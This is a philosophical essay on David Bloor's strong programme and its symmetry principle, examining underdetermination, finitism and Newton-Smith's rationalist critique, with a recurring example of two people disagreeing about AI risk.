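In a 1982 paper, Barnes and Bloor argued that one thing is evidence for another only when "set in the context of assumptions which give it meaning" (quoted in Shahryari). For example, phrenologists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh felt the bumps on people's skulls to learn about their characters. Kusch explains that they believed the mind has between 27 and 35 faculties, each faculty has its own organ in the brain, a larger organ means a stronger faculty, and the skull follows the shape of the brain. A bump in the right place was evidence of, say, a talent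 for music only under these assumptions.

The same is true of good evidence. A shadow on an X-ray is evidence of disease only to someone who assumes a good deal about X-rays and lungs. But this doesn't show that the assumptions have social causes. People learn some assumptions from teachers, work out others from their own observations, and may get others from the way human perception works. A man who has lived alone on an island for years can take smoke on the horizon as evidence of a ship, because he once saw ships giving off smoke.

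Bloor also traced scientists' assumptions to their interests, a separate claim that needs historical evidence. Steven Shapin tried to provide some in a 1979 study of the Edinburgh phrenologists, most of whom came from the rising middle class. Traditional philosophers had recognised only six mental faculties, and the phrenologists' longer list suggested that a greater variety of professions was natural. Traditional philosophers had also drawn a sharp line between spirit and body, which people used as an image of the line between the governing elite and the workers. The phrenologists weakened this contrast by making the brain the organ of the mind.

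Shapin did not say that social interests were the only cause. The phrenologists were curious about the brain and discovered a good deal about it, including that its grey and white matter have different functions. Shapin's study gives some reason to think that their social position made phrenology more attractive to them. But a theory can suit people who believe it for other reasons, just as a verdict can suit a juror who was convinced by the fingerprints. To tell whether their interests made a difference, a historian would want to know whether people of another class who heard the same lectures and examined the same skulls were harder to convince.

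### Evidence that fits more than one theory

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. They could have given up Newton's law of gravitation. Instead, some supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, some supposed there was another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan. This time there was no planet, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

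The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the propositions behind it is false, but not which one. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further, saying that people can keep holding any statement true if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, scholars in many fields casually appeal to it to argue that something besides evidence must settle what scientists believe. Sociologists of science have typically named political interests or the pursuit of power and influence.

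In a passage from *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, quoted in Schantz and Seidel's *The Problem of Relativism in the Sociology of (Scientific) Knowledge* (2011), Bloor wrote that experience affects theories but does not uniquely support any of them. Something other than the physical world must therefore help to settle which theory people accept, and he concluded that "the theoretical component of knowledge is a social component".

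Lõhkivi (2002), in *The 'Science Wars' and the Duhem-Quine Argument of Underdetermination*, sets out the steps of the underdetermination argument as sociologists first used it. The evidence does not give scientists rational grounds for choosing one theory over its rivals, so they must choose on other grounds, such as their social circumstances. Their choice therefore needs a purely social explanation. Lõhkivi points out that this argument damages the strong programme, because it brings in social causes only where reasons do not settle the choice, as Laudan recommended. If philosophers found rational grounds that settled a choice, sociologists would have nothing left to explain about it.

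In *The underdetermination of theory by data and the "strong programme"*, Samir Okasha (2000) defended the sociologists' argument against two well-known replies, one of them Laudan's. But he distinguished several versions of underdetermination, some of them trivial, and concluded that nobody has shown that the version the argument needs is true.

Evidence does not logically guarantee a general theory. Even if every raven anyone has seen is black, the next one may be white. But this doesn't mean that the evidence equally supports the theory that all ravens are black and the theory that they are black until next Tuesday and white afterwards. Social causes alone could explain scientists' choices only if the evidence often supported rival theories equally well by every reasonable standard. The search for the planet Vulcan gives little support to the idea that this happens often. Astronomers could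 keep Newton's theory by supposing that Vulcan existed, but each failed search made this less plausible.

In *Underdetermination and the explanation of theory-acceptance*, Jones replied that Okasha's objection was too weak. Jones argued that there is very good reason to doubt the argument's last step, that if the evidence underdetermines a theory, scientists' acceptance of the theory needs a sociological explanation.

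A medical example supports Jones's conclusion. A doctor diagnoses measles from a patient's rash and test results. A rare disease she has never heard of would have produced the same rash and results. The evidence doesn't decide between the two diseases, but it is still why she believes the patient has measles. She never chose between them, so there is no choice for a social cause to explain. Bloor could reply that she hasn't heard of the other disease because her medical school didn't teach it, which would be a social cause. He might well be right, but we would have to learn that from her history, not from the fact that the evidence fits both diseases. And if she did know about both, she might have chosen measles because she was tired or had seen a case the week before.

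Bloor's argument is more convincing when scientists disagree about much the same evidence, since something must then explain the difference between them. Kusch discusses Bloor's example of Robert Millikan, who thought that no electric charge is smaller than the electron's, and Felix Ehrenhaft, who thought that smaller charges exist. Bloor accepted that electrons helped cause Millikan's belief. But electrons also affected Ehrenhaft's experiments, so Bloor thought they could not explain why the two men disagreed.

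Lewens objected that this doesn't work in general. Suppose Jim enters a cave and sees Bigfoot while John sleeps outside. Bigfoot is part of the reason only Jim believes Bigfoot is in the cave. Nick Tosh made a related objection about Millikan and Ehrenhaft. They set up their experiments differently, and Tosh thought this difference, together with the actual charge of the electron, explained why they reached different conclusions. If he was right, the further cause Bloor was looking for was partly the apparatus. A sociologist can still ask why each man built his apparatus as he did, and the answer may include his training, his rivals or the equipment he could afford.

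### Deciding what counts as agreement

Shahryari explains that Bloor relied on more than underdetermination. He also argued that the standards scientists use to choose between theories, such as simplicity, themselves need explaining, and that expert consensus explains which standards a community uses.

Bloor's best example comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn. Suppose a textbook table lists a theory's predictions as 1.414, 1.732 and 2.236, and the experimental results as 1.418, 1.725 and 2.237. The largest difference is 0.007, or about 0.4 percent. Kuhn thought that students learn from such tables what their profession counts as "reasonable agreement", and that they cannot find a standard for this anywhere else. Bloor compares the standard to money. A metal disc is a coin because people treat it as one, and a difference of 0.007 is small enough because physicists treat it that way. Exact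 agreement would not be better. Kuhn remarked that when a student's results come too close to the predictions, teachers usually suspect the student of tampering with the data.

This example does show a social cause. Students learn from their profession how much disagreement to accept, and without such a standard they could not tell whether an experiment had confirmed the theory. But physicists can have other reasons for the standard. If they know that their instrument is often wrong by up to 0.01, they have good reason to accept a difference of 0.007, regardless of the textbook's standard.

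Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only if chance alone would produce a signal that strong no more than about once in 3.5 million tries. Many psychologists have accepted one in twenty. Both figures are conventions, and a student picks up whichever one her field uses. But particle physicists had a reason to be strict, since weaker signals had often disappeared when they collected more data. A sociologist explaining why a physicist today rejects a weak signal would have to mention both the convention and the experience that led to it.

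### Past uses and the next use

Barnes and Bloor also defended finitism, the view that the past uses of a concept do not determine its next use. Bloor told Briatte that finitism had developed the strong programme without changing its basic assumptions.

In his chapter of Schantz and Seidel's collection, Barnes explains the idea with a long row of objects, the first red and the last yellow, in which nobody can see any difference in colour between neighbours. Someone who calls the first object red, and then gives each object the same label as the one before it, will end up calling a yellow object red. To avoid this, people have to stop calling the objects red somewhere, but they can't work out where by comparing neighbours. They could adopt a rule, such as stopping when the objects become too orange, but then they would have to decide what counts as too orange.

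Bloor applies the same idea to learning the word "pendulum". A teacher points to the pendulum in a grandfather clock and tells a child what it is called. Later the child sees a lamp swinging on a chain and has to decide whether the word applies to it. The lamp resembles the pendulum in some ways and not in others. If the child had only her own sense of similarity to go by, whatever seemed right to her would be right. Bloor argues that teachers and other speakers establish the difference between correct and incorrect use by correcting her. He concludes that every concept, even that of a physical thing, has a social component.

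"Goal" is a word of this kind in the argument about AI. Ruth first learned it from talk about people and animals, and she now applies it to AI systems, as the researchers she reads do. Martin replies that a program doesn't have goals any more than a river has the goal of reaching the sea. On the finitist view, earlier uses of the word don't settle which of them is right, and the people each of them reads and talks to may help explain how they use it. But they could also stop using the word. Ruth could say that some systems, when blocked, keep finding new ways to bring about the same result. Martin could then test whether this is true, and their disagreement would no longer depend on what counts as a goal.

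Finitism makes a stronger case for social influence than underdetermination does, because nobody learns a language alone. But the next use of a word also has causes that are not social. People agree about which things are red partly because they have similar eyes. Bloor himself says that speakers respond both to their material surroundings and to one another. His argument about pendulums mainly concerns what makes a use of a word correct, whereas a causal explanation must account for why someone used it. Even if the community determines what counts as red, a child may call a ball red simply because of how it looks to her.

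Bloor's explanation of the disagreement between Millikan and Ehrenhaft raises a further difficulty. He left out electrons because they had affected both men. By the same reasoning, a sociologist explaining why only Ruth was convinced would have to leave out the shared language that allows both her and Martin to have beliefs about AI, and find some difference between them. It might be a social difference, such as the schools they went to, but finitism does not show that there is one.

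### "Epistemic factors are really social factors"

Bloor argued in a 1984 paper that "epistemic factors are really social factors". He was replying to the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who had distinguished epistemic factors, such as evidence and argument, from social ones. In a passage that Shahryari quotes, Bloor wrote that reasons and inferences depend on "patterns of training, conventions of use", and the historical circumstances in which people use them. Barnes and Bloor had already applied similar thinking to logic, arguing that any attempt to justify deduction has to use deduction.

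Whether Bloor's conclusion is plausible depends on what "social" means. Lõhkivi distinguishes a traditional sense, which covers only causes that have nothing to do with evidence or reasoning, from a broader sense that also includes the standards scientists use to choose theories. Iseda describes a similar shift in how sociologists use the word, and thinks it makes cooperation with philosophers possible. In the traditional sense, Bloor's claim would mean that evidence and argument are really things like class interest or national pride, and none of his arguments comes close to showing this. In the broader sense, his claim is much more plausible but much less surprising. Ruth learned at university how to judge an argument, so her judgment has a social cause, but the argument is still her reason.

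Bloor's claim that epistemic factors "are" social factors is also unclear. Shahryari reports that Martin Kusch uses the term "sociologism" for the view that all arguments, theories and reasons are social entities, and distinguishes several forms of it. In the reductive form, each kind of rational thing is identical with a kind of social thing, and there are laws connecting them. One such law might be that people accept arguments of a certain type in societies with a certain structure. Bloor told Kusch privately that he held this reductive view.

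Kusch thinks a weaker form fits Bloor's work better. In this form, a particular argument at a particular time in history is identical with a particular social institution, but no strict laws connect types of argument with types of society. This resembles Davidson's view of mental and physical events. The weaker form also implies that what is rational depends on social facts, so two communities that differ in which arguments are good must also differ socially.

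Bloor's arguments don't establish even the weaker identity. At most they show that nothing could count as a reason without some social practice. But one thing can depend on another without being a kind of it, as plants depend on water. The examples of phrenology, the textbook table and the word "pendulum" support the claim that reasons depend on social practices, but they don't show that reasons consist entirely of them.

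### Shahryari's objection

Bloor nevertheless made the stronger claim. In 2011 he wrote that rational causes are "really nothing more than a species of social causes". Shahryari argues that he cannot combine this claim with his complaint about historians and philosophers such as Lakatos and Laudan. In slightly simplified form, the argument is:

1. An explanation is asymmetrical if it cites different types of cause for rational and irrational beliefs.
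2. Explaining rational beliefs by reasons and irrational beliefs by social causes is asymmetrical.
3. Therefore, reasons and social causes are different types of cause.
4. But reasons are social causes, so the two are of the same type.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other.

Bloor's complaint depends on the first two steps, and the fourth is his own conclusion about reasons. If he keeps the fourth, he has to give up the second. A historian who explains successes by reasons and failures by prejudice has then cited social causes for both, and so has followed the symmetry principle.

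Shahryari illustrates this with Bloor's 2011 book about early theories of how wings produce lift. German researchers accepted a theory based on the circulation of air around the wing, while British researchers preferred one in which the flow of air breaks away from it. A historian who followed Lakatos might say that the Germans had good reasons and that economic pressure or bad philosophy misled the British. Bloor opposed this kind of history, but if reasons are social causes, it is hard to see how he can call it asymmetrical.

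Shahryari thinks the argument is conclusive, but it depends on using "type" in the same sense throughout. Gold and iron are both metals, but different types of metal. Bloor could likewise say that reasons and prejudices are different types of social cause, and his phrase "a species of social causes" even suggests this. Steps 3 and 4 would then be compatible. But he would still have to explain which differences between causes matter to the symmetry principle, and he could not choose them just so that Lakatos would violate it. Freedman doubts that any sensible way of sorting causes would treat them all as the same type.

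### Two ways to repair the view

Shahryari suggests two solutions. The first is to treat reasons and social causes as belonging to different levels of explanation. The historian of aviation explains the German theory only by the Germans' reasons, but looks for deeper causes of the British theory. The explanation is asymmetrical because it goes deeper for one side. To correct it, the historian would have to find out what reasons the British had, and also what led the Germans to find their own reasons convincing. The British did have reasons. Barnes notes in Schantz and Seidel's collection that they tried to design wings in accordance with scientific principles, whereas the Germans, who built the better aircraft, knowingly used designs that conflicted with those principles.

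The second is to say that social factors make up only part of a reason. Step 4 is then false, and Bloor can still call Lakatos's explanations asymmetrical. Shahryari thinks Bloor's arguments are compatible with this view, but admits that some of Bloor's statements are not. Bloor would have to treat those statements as slips and say what else a reason consists of.

Bloor's account of pendulums suggests an answer. He argues that a swinging stone becomes a pendulum when people classify, measure and use it in certain ways, but it remains a material object. Similarly, fingerprints count as evidence in court because people accept the practice of matching them to individuals, but that acceptance did not put this defendant's prints on the window. The juror's reason therefore depends partly on a social practice and partly on what the defendant touched.

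This is a more believable account of reasons, but it makes Bloor's complaint harder to justify. If reasons and other social causes are different types, an accurate explanation may sometimes have to be asymmetrical, for instance if the argument convinced Ruth and only his savings kept Martin from agreeing. Bloor could insist that both beliefs have some social causes. That would be a good reason to look for social causes in both cases, but not to expect the same types of cause to explain both beliefs.

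The first repair is better because it identifies a mistake Lakatos actually made, which was to stop at the reasons for beliefs he considered rational. A sociologist who avoids this mistake can accept that the argument convinced Ruth and that money influenced Martin. The sociologist would also ask why Ruth trusts arguments of this kind, and would ask this even if she is right about AI.

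## Newton-Smith's case that explaining belief by reasons breaks symmetry

In the tenth chapter of *The Rationality of Science*, Newton-Smith argued that a sociologist who says that an argument convinced Ruth and that money influenced Martin breaks the symmetry principle but does nothing wrong. He called the chapter "Strong Programmes" because he thought that Lakatos and Laudan had a strong programme of their own, which was as mistaken as Bloor's. He agreed with Bloor that historians should keep their own opinion of a theory out of their explanation of why people believed it, but he denied that all beliefs must therefore have the same type of explanation.

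### Explaining without agreeing

Newton-Smith began with an example of explaining an action. A diligent and successful student gives up philosophy for Chinese, and his worried teachers ask why. They learn that he wants an academic career more than he wants to study the subject he most enjoys. He believes that there will be no jobs teaching philosophy, that he has a reasonable chance of one in Chinese studies, and that he can reach the required standard. His desires and beliefs explain the switch by showing that he thought it was the best way to get what he wanted.

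The explanation relies only on what the student wanted and believed. It holds even if his teachers think an academic career is a foolish thing to want, or know that the Chinese departments are about to close or that he got his view of the job market from a stranger on a train. Newton-Smith called this a minimal rational account, or "minirat". His "maxirat" is an endorsing account, which relies on the explainer's agreement with the goals or beliefs it cites.

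The student's goal and beliefs look much like what Davidson called a primary reason, but Newton-Smith doesn't seem to have relied on Davidson. The chapter never mentions Davidson, and the book's bibliography lists his papers on truth and interpretation but not "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

Minimal accounts cover nearly everything scientists do, including much that Lakatos and Laudan would have left to sociologists. A scientist of an earlier century works on the theory that most pleases the church because he hopes for high church office. A young scientist who wants tenure joins the head of department's research programme, though he thinks it inferior. Neither is choosing as a scientist should, but a historian can explain both choices in the same way as the switch to Chinese. Only actions people take against their own better judgment need a different type of explanation. Newton-Smith thought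 these were rare and left them to psychoanalysis.

He also granted Bloor and Barnes that social and economic conditions help give people their goals, and that historians should investigate these conditions whatever the goals are. Anyone who asks what made one scientist want high office in the church should also ask what makes others want to understand the physical world.

The same method works for a scientific community. Max Planck proposed a single formula for the radiation that a black body gives off at any temperature. Physicists already had one formula for low temperatures and another for high ones. They preferred Planck's partly because they thought a good theory should unify what earlier theories had treated separately. A historian who doubts that unification is a mark of a good theory can still give this explanation, since it requires only that the physicists thought so. Newton-Smith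 concluded that historians need a series of models of good method, one for each period, rather than the single modern model that Lakatos applied to everyone.

### Seven planets and seven virtues

Newton-Smith complained that Bloor, Barnes and Lakatos failed to distinguish explaining a belief from explaining an action. One explains an action by showing that it was a means to something the person wanted. In many cases, one explains a belief by finding the person's reasons for it and showing that they supported believing it rather than disbelieving it or suspending judgment.

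In Newton-Smith's example, a man living before Copernicus believes that there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. Most modern readers see no connection between virtues and astronomy, but this man may also believe that God made a harmonious world in which human beings and the cosmos mirror each other. If so, he has a reason to infer the number of planets from the number of virtues. A historian can explain his belief this way without agreeing that there are seven planets or that counting virtues is a way to find out.

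Newton-Smith said that such a person is "following the dictates of reason", by which he meant that what the person would offer as his reason for a belief really does give him a reason to hold it, given his experiences and other beliefs. Reasons therefore depend on context. The virtues support a conclusion about planets only for someone who believes in the cosmic mirror. But once the historian has described all the relevant beliefs, there is a right answer about whether the virtues support the conclusion, and the believer himself may get it wrong.

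Newton-Smith's definition has a gap. The juror who believed the defendant guilty because of his accent would have offered the fingerprints as her reason, and they do support her belief. By his definition she follows the dictates of reason, and he says that showing this explains her belief. It doesn't, because the fingerprints were not her operative reason. Here he needed Davidson's argument that a reason explains a belief only if it made a difference. He could easily have added this requirement, since he made a similar demand of historians who explain why a scientific community changed its theory.

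### Isabel's chair

Newton-Smith gave separate arguments against symmetry for simple perceptual beliefs and for general ones. The argument about perception concerns two people who both believe they are sitting on a chair. Isabel is right. Icabod is sitting on the floor, but he sincerely talks about his chair and tries to swing his legs as if he were on one. Isabel holds her belief because there is a chair under her and her senses are working normally. Icabod's belief needs a different explanation, such as a hallucinogenic drug or a psychiatric disorder that affects his perception.

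Both explanations cite causes, so they are consistent with Bloor's tenet of causality. But the chair that makes Isabel's belief true is also one of its causes. Icabod's belief is false because there is no chair, and the absence of a chair did not cause him to believe there was one. Newton-Smith concluded that we must know whether a simple perceptual belief is true before we can begin to choose the right kind of explanation for it.

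Newton-Smith was right that an explainer sometimes has to know about the thing the belief is about. A psychologist who refused to find out whether there was a chair in the room could not properly explain either belief. But the explanations of true and false beliefs don't differ as neatly as the example suggests. A straight stick looks bent when it is half under water. A child with healthy eyes who has taken no drugs may believe that it is bent, and the straight stick that makes her belief false is also one of its causes. And if someone slid a chair under Icabod without his noticing, his belief would become true but its explanation would stay the same.

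A chair is among the causes of Isabel's belief but not of Icabod's. A sociologist can ask whether a chair helped cause anyone's belief without first sorting the beliefs into true and false. Bloor could also explain the beliefs of Isabel, Icabod and the child with one theory of perception, which describes how people's experience depends on the condition of their surroundings, eyes and brains. Newton-Smith suspected that Bloor and Barnes would concede such simple cases, because they already allowed that the physical environment helps to cause beliefs. He also accepted that the argument does not extend to scientific theories. Nobody encounters a general truth the way Isabel encounters her chair, and a historian may not know whether a theory is true.

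### The slave owner

Newton-Smith's argument about general beliefs matters more for the history of science. In his example, a slave owner defends slavery by claiming that black people are less intelligent than white people. The owner's evidence is much weaker than he would demand before agreeing that one breed of horse is less intelligent than another. The claim also fits badly with his religious belief that God created all men equal in potential. Newton-Smith suggested that the man believes it at least partly because it serves his interest as an owner of cheap labour, and that the evidence he offers is a rationalization.

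The slave owner and the man who counted virtues both hold false beliefs, and a modern historian would reject the reasons each man gives. Yet the historian explains the virtue counter's belief by his own reasons, and the slave owner's belief by an interest that the slave owner would deny had influenced him. Newton-Smith thinks this difference is enough to refute the symmetry principle.

It also counts against Lakatos and Laudan. They would have left both men's beliefs for sociologists to explain, since neither man reasoned as a modern scientist should, whereas Newton-Smith leaves them only the slave owner's. By his standard, Newton could have believed in absolute space for reasons, even if Reichenbach was right that those reasons were not scientific evidence.

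Not every failure of reasoning is a rationalization. Newton-Smith also mentioned carelessness, lack of intelligence, lack of interest in the question, and hunches the person can give no further reason for. A clerk who adds up a column wrongly usually gains nothing from the wrong total. If Martin read the argument about AI on a crowded train and missed a step, his savings may have had nothing to do with his disbelief.

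In Newton-Smith's example, the belief that comes from an interest is also false and badly supported, but such a belief can be true and well supported. A factory owner of the same period, whose competitors use slaves, might believe that black people are as intelligent as white people and be able to cite good evidence for it. But he might never have weighed that evidence, and might believe the same without it, because he wants slavery abolished before it ruins him. His interest would then explain his belief, even though the belief is true and he has good reasons available.

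Reasons can therefore explain a false belief, and interests can explain a true one. A historian who discovered this in the two men's letters would not have favoured true beliefs over false ones, and Bloor would have little to object to. Newton-Smith's argument refutes the idea that a single type of cause, such as interests, explains every belief. It also shows that a historian who looks for operative reasons will find them in some cases but not others. But it doesn't show that true beliefs as a group need one type of explanation and false beliefs another.

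In *The Edinburgh connection II*, Nola argues that advocates of the strong programme overlooked an important model for explaining false, irrational and unsuccessful beliefs, and that this model undercuts much of the opposition they wrongly set up between themselves and philosophers. Newton-Smith's man with the seven virtues supports this kind of diagnosis, since the man's error can be explained without a distorting interest or a failure of reasoning.

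### An interest in being reasonable

Newton-Smith thought sociologists were right to be puzzled by philosophers who treat good reasoning as if it needed no explanation. He argued that people reason well because everyone always has an interest in doing so, since people who never adjusted their beliefs to their experience would not survive for long. Historians leave this interest out because it is too obvious, just as an insurance inspector who says a short circuit caused a fire doesn't add that there was oxygen in the room. When someone reasons badly, we want to know which other interest interfered.

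But interests now explain both sides. An interest in survival explains why the man with the seven virtues followed his reasons, and an interest in cheap labour explains why the slave owner did not. Newton-Smith still maintained that symmetry fails, because one interest is general and the other particular, but that is a weak basis for calling them different types of cause. Bloor and Barnes had always been keen to explain beliefs by interests, and Newton-Smith, their critic, had supplied an interest for the one group of beliefs that seemed not to need any.

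A better defence of Newton-Smith's distinction compares the effects of the two interests. The slave owner's interest favours a particular conclusion, so he would probably have believed much the same thing if his evidence had been different. An interest in reasoning well makes a person's conclusions depend on the evidence, without favouring any conclusion about planets. If the church had taught that there were eight virtues, the man who believed in seven planets would have expected eight. To explain his belief, a historian has to mention the seven virtues, but can treat the man's interest in survival as a background condition, like the oxygen.

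The standing interest also explains less than Newton-Smith hoped. If everybody has it, it can't explain why the slave owner reasons carefully about horses and carelessly about people. Bloor argued in the same way that electrons could not explain why Millikan and Ehrenhaft disagreed. Survival also doesn't obviously require good reasoning on every topic. Someone who reasons badly about whether the ice will hold may drown, but miscounting the planets is rarely dangerous. Newton-Smith admitted that acting on a false belief is sometimes in a person's interest, and a slave owner who started to doubt his own view would have put his income at risk.

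An explanation of why scientists reason carefully probably has to be more local. Iseda argues that because science is a collective activity, any rationality that scientists develop and maintain should have an institutional basis that sociologists can analyse. A physicist may check her apparatus a third time because she knows that other laboratories will try to repeat her result, as they did with Weber's. That explains her care better than the survival of the species does. Freedman adds that a person's commitment to her community's standards can be the decisive cause of a belief, even if those standards have entirely social origins. Newton-Smith would not have objected, since in his next chapter he asked for a social account of how scientific method arose and why anyone took it up.

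Sociologists therefore have something to explain about both good and bad reasoning. But the rival laboratories explain only why the physicist checked her apparatus. If she found a loose cable and withdrew her result, the cable explains why she no longer believes it.

### Who decides what supports what

Newton-Smith's historian doesn't have to judge whether a belief is true, or whether it would be reasonable to hold it today. But the historian must still judge whether the person's reasons supported the belief in context, because that judgment determines whether to go on to look for interests. The favouritism that Bloor complained about could return here. A historian who is charmed by medieval cosmology may keep finding background beliefs until the seven virtues make sense, while one who detests the slave owner may not look for any.

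With enough background beliefs, almost any reason can support almost any conclusion. If the slave owner also believes that God lets masters see the true nature of those they rule, a few anecdotes may be enough evidence for him. Newton-Smith mentions a scientist who prefers a theory because his mother recommended it after consulting her Ouija board. His reason is not scientifically respectable, but if he has complete faith in Ouija boards, he may still be following the dictates of reason. The same may be true of Lehrer's lawyer when he trusts his tarot cards. A historian therefore needs evidence that the person held the extra belief, and preferably that he relied on it when nothing was at stake.

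The comparison with horses is a good way to get such evidence because it tests the slave owner by his own standards, which the historian can look for in his letters and account books. A double standard doesn't prove that an interest influenced his belief, but it is a reason to suspect so. The same test applies to the disagreement about AI. If Martin says he ignores predictions of disasters that have never happened, one can ask whether he would also ignore a warning about a new type of bridge. If Ruth says she accepts whatever follows from plausible premises, one can ask whether she does so when the conclusion is dull.

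Even this test requires judgment. The slave owner might reply that he has lived among the people he enslaves for forty years and knows very little about horses, so the cases differ. Finitists would add that his past judgments about horses don't determine what he must say about people. And Davidson was surely right that an observer must use some standards of his own to see one thing as a reason for another. Still, Newton-Smith asks less of the historian than Lakatos did. Two historians who disagree about whether AI is dangerous can agree that Ruth's premises support her conclusion.

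The historian may not need to judge even this before giving an explanation. A gambler has seen black come up six times in a row and feels sure that the next number will be red. He knows that past spins don't affect the next one. The run of black doesn't support his belief, even given his other beliefs, but it is why he holds it, and no interest need have influenced him. Newton-Smith would have to say that the gambler isn't following the dictates of reason and look for a different sort of explanation. It seems simpler to say that he reasoned badly. A historian can first find out what led someone to a belief, by asking what would have changed his mind, and then consider whether it was a good reason.

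This order of inquiry also satisfies methodological symmetry, Bloor's later requirement that investigators not base the kind of explanation they give for a belief on their own verdict about it. Here they base it on evidence about the person who holds the belief.

### Explaining success

Five years later the student of Chinese has a university post. His belief that there were jobs in Chinese studies explains why he switched, whether or not it was true. But the belief must have been true, or nearly so, to help explain why he now has a job.

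Newton-Smith thought the same holds for science. A minimal account can explain why physicists gave up one theory for another, but not why the new theory was an improvement. To explain that, the historian has to say the physicists' beliefs about how to choose a theory were at least partly correct, which makes the explanation an endorsing account.

Newton-Smith began with the fact that scientists can now predict and manipulate the world better than their predecessors could, which even Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, both critics of the rationalist picture, accepted. He thought the best explanation was that theories have come closer to the truth. He did not think current theories are strictly true, and he expected all of them to be rejected eventually, but he held that Einstein's followers had captured more truth than Newton's. He argued that a community that picked its theories to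 please the church, or that had completely mistaken ideas about evidence, would be most unlikely to make this kind of progress. He concluded that scientists must have had methods with some truth in them and must have used them to choose their theories.

Newton-Smith would explain failure in a similar way. If a science had steadily got worse, he would first ask whether its practitioners had false beliefs about method. If their methods seemed sound, he would expect to find that they lacked the necessary institutions, or that something outside science had distorted their decisions. Barnes had described scientific models as parts of "an endlessly unfolding chain", each of which scientists construct and later abandon. Newton-Smith agreed that models form such a chain, but thought Barnes had missed that it has a direction.

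Newton-Smith goes too far in calling his explanation of progress the only possible one. In the eighteenth century, some naval doctors recommended lemon juice for scurvy because they thought that acids cured it. The juice actually worked because it contains vitamin C, so a false theory had led them to an effective treatment. Even so, nobody can explain why the sailors recovered without relying on some view of what lemon juice does to the body. An explanation of success has to draw on what the explainer takes to be true, even if the people who succeeded were partly wrong about why they did.

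Tuchańska, in *British Discussion of the Explanation of Science*, also objects that Newton-Smith never shows that science's overall movement towards truth results only from individual choices of truer theories. Without showing this, she argues, he must either count every change of theory as scientifically rational or provide criteria for telling which changes helped. Newton-Smith also admitted that nobody had yet given a fully satisfactory analysis of what it means for one false theory to be closer to the truth than another. These gaps are serious for his account of progress as a whole, but they matter less for a single success, such as the discovery of Neptune, where one can say fairly exactly what the astronomers got right.

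Newton-Smith thought that symmetry fails once we admit that explaining progress requires such verdicts. This does not follow, because the symmetry principle covers only why people hold their beliefs, not how well those beliefs turn out. The teachers could explain in the same way why their student chose Chinese and why his friend chose Greek, and then add that only one of them found work because only one was right about the jobs. Bloor could explain progress in physics similarly without giving up the symmetry principle.

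But a theory's success can also affect what people believe later. Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune because it was very nearly right about how planets attract each other, and finding Neptune gave them more confidence in it. The theory's approximate truth therefore helps explain why they went on believing it. This still fits the symmetry principle, because astronomers were responding to what they saw through their telescopes both when they found Neptune and when failed searches for Vulcan later weakened their confidence in the theory.

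### Why Einstein's theory won

Newton-Smith also argued against the kind of social explanation he thought Bloor and Barnes hoped to provide, one based on laws connecting social conditions with beliefs. Bloor had asked why the methods of mathematics underwent a revolution in the 1840s, and traced it to the introduction of centralised, bureaucratic criteria for academic appointments in Germany. This approach seemed to leave the mathematicians' own reasoning out of the explanation.

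The sociologist Lewis Feuer had suggested something similar about physics. He claimed that people around 1905 would not have listened to radical ideas about space and time if they had not already become used to radical ideas in politics. Newton-Smith was willing to suppose this was true, since someone who sees their political world falling apart may well lose confidence in their scientific theories too. But this would explain only why physicists were ready for some new theory, not why they accepted Einstein's rather than those of Hendrik Lorentz or Henri Poincaré, which were also available. He said that to explain that choice, one has to look at the principles by which physicists compared theories.

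To predict a particular theory, a more detailed sociology would need laws linking very specific social conditions to very specific theories. Newton-Smith pointed out that conditions described in such detail would probably occur only once, so nobody could tell a law from a coincidence. Such laws would also let a sociologist derive the next century's physics from a description of its social conditions.

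This is a good argument against explaining a theory's content by the general mood of the time. Ruth may have read about AI only because it was in the news that spring, but the argument she read, not the news, explains why she came away worried about losing control of it rather than about losing her job.

It is less clear that the argument favours reasons over social causes in general. Social causes can be quite specific. A young physicist may have chosen Einstein's theory over Lorentz's because his supervisor taught it and the other laboratory's supervisor did not, and historians can discover this without knowing any law about supervisors. Davidson's point about causes and laws therefore supports Bloor as much as it supported the defenders of reasons. Lorentz's theory also predicted the same results as Einstein's for the experiments physicists could then perform, so those who preferred Einstein's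 had to rely on something else. They may have distrusted Lorentz's undetectable ether, for example, and Bloor would want to know where they had learned to distrust it.

The argument also doesn't show any difference between good theories and bad ones. Political unrest cannot explain why anxious people took up one false theory rather than another. The class interests of the Edinburgh phrenologists may explain why they liked a long list of mental faculties, but not why the list included an organ for music. In both cases the historian has to look at what the believers read, observed and inferred.

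Newton-Smith also warned that sociologists may not be able to describe a social group separately from its beliefs. Most people who study bees think that bees dance to tell each other where to find nectar, but a group of dissidents denied this. If a sociologist identifies the dissidents only as those who deny it, their membership of the group cannot explain the denial. He did not present this objection as decisive, and it isn't. The sociologist can describe the same people as former students of a certain teacher, and then find out whether her other students also deny it.

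### Bloor's replies

Bloor continued to defend the principle against its critics. His 1991 afterword to *Knowledge and Social Imagery* discusses attacks on the strong programme and includes a section titled "Symmetry Lost and Symmetry Regained".

Bloor had made his most direct reply before Newton-Smith's book appeared, in unpublished 1979 notes on a paper by the philosopher Martin Hollis. Newton-Smith quotes these notes. Critics had argued that sociologists cannot do without the distinction between true and false beliefs, or between reasonable and unreasonable ones. Newton-Smith's version of this argument was that we cannot find out what people believe unless we assess some of their beliefs. For example, if observers had no idea which of Icabod's beliefs were true, they couldn't tell that by "chair" he meant a chair. Bloor replied that investigators may evaluate the beliefs they study, and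 may use theories that imply such evaluations, as long as they explain the beliefs they accept and the beliefs they reject with the same resources.

This answers the argument about Icabod's words well and deals with most of the argument about Isabel's chair, but it works less well for the slave owner. Newton-Smith disagreed with both the slave owner and the man who counted virtues, yet he explained the first man's belief by an interest and the second's by his reasons, so disagreement was not why he appealed to an interest. Bloor could say that the "same resources" include both reasons and interests, and that a historian should be ready to use either for anyone. But he would then be accepting Newton-Smith's main claim about what explains the two beliefs, and they would disagree only about whether to call the result symmetrical.

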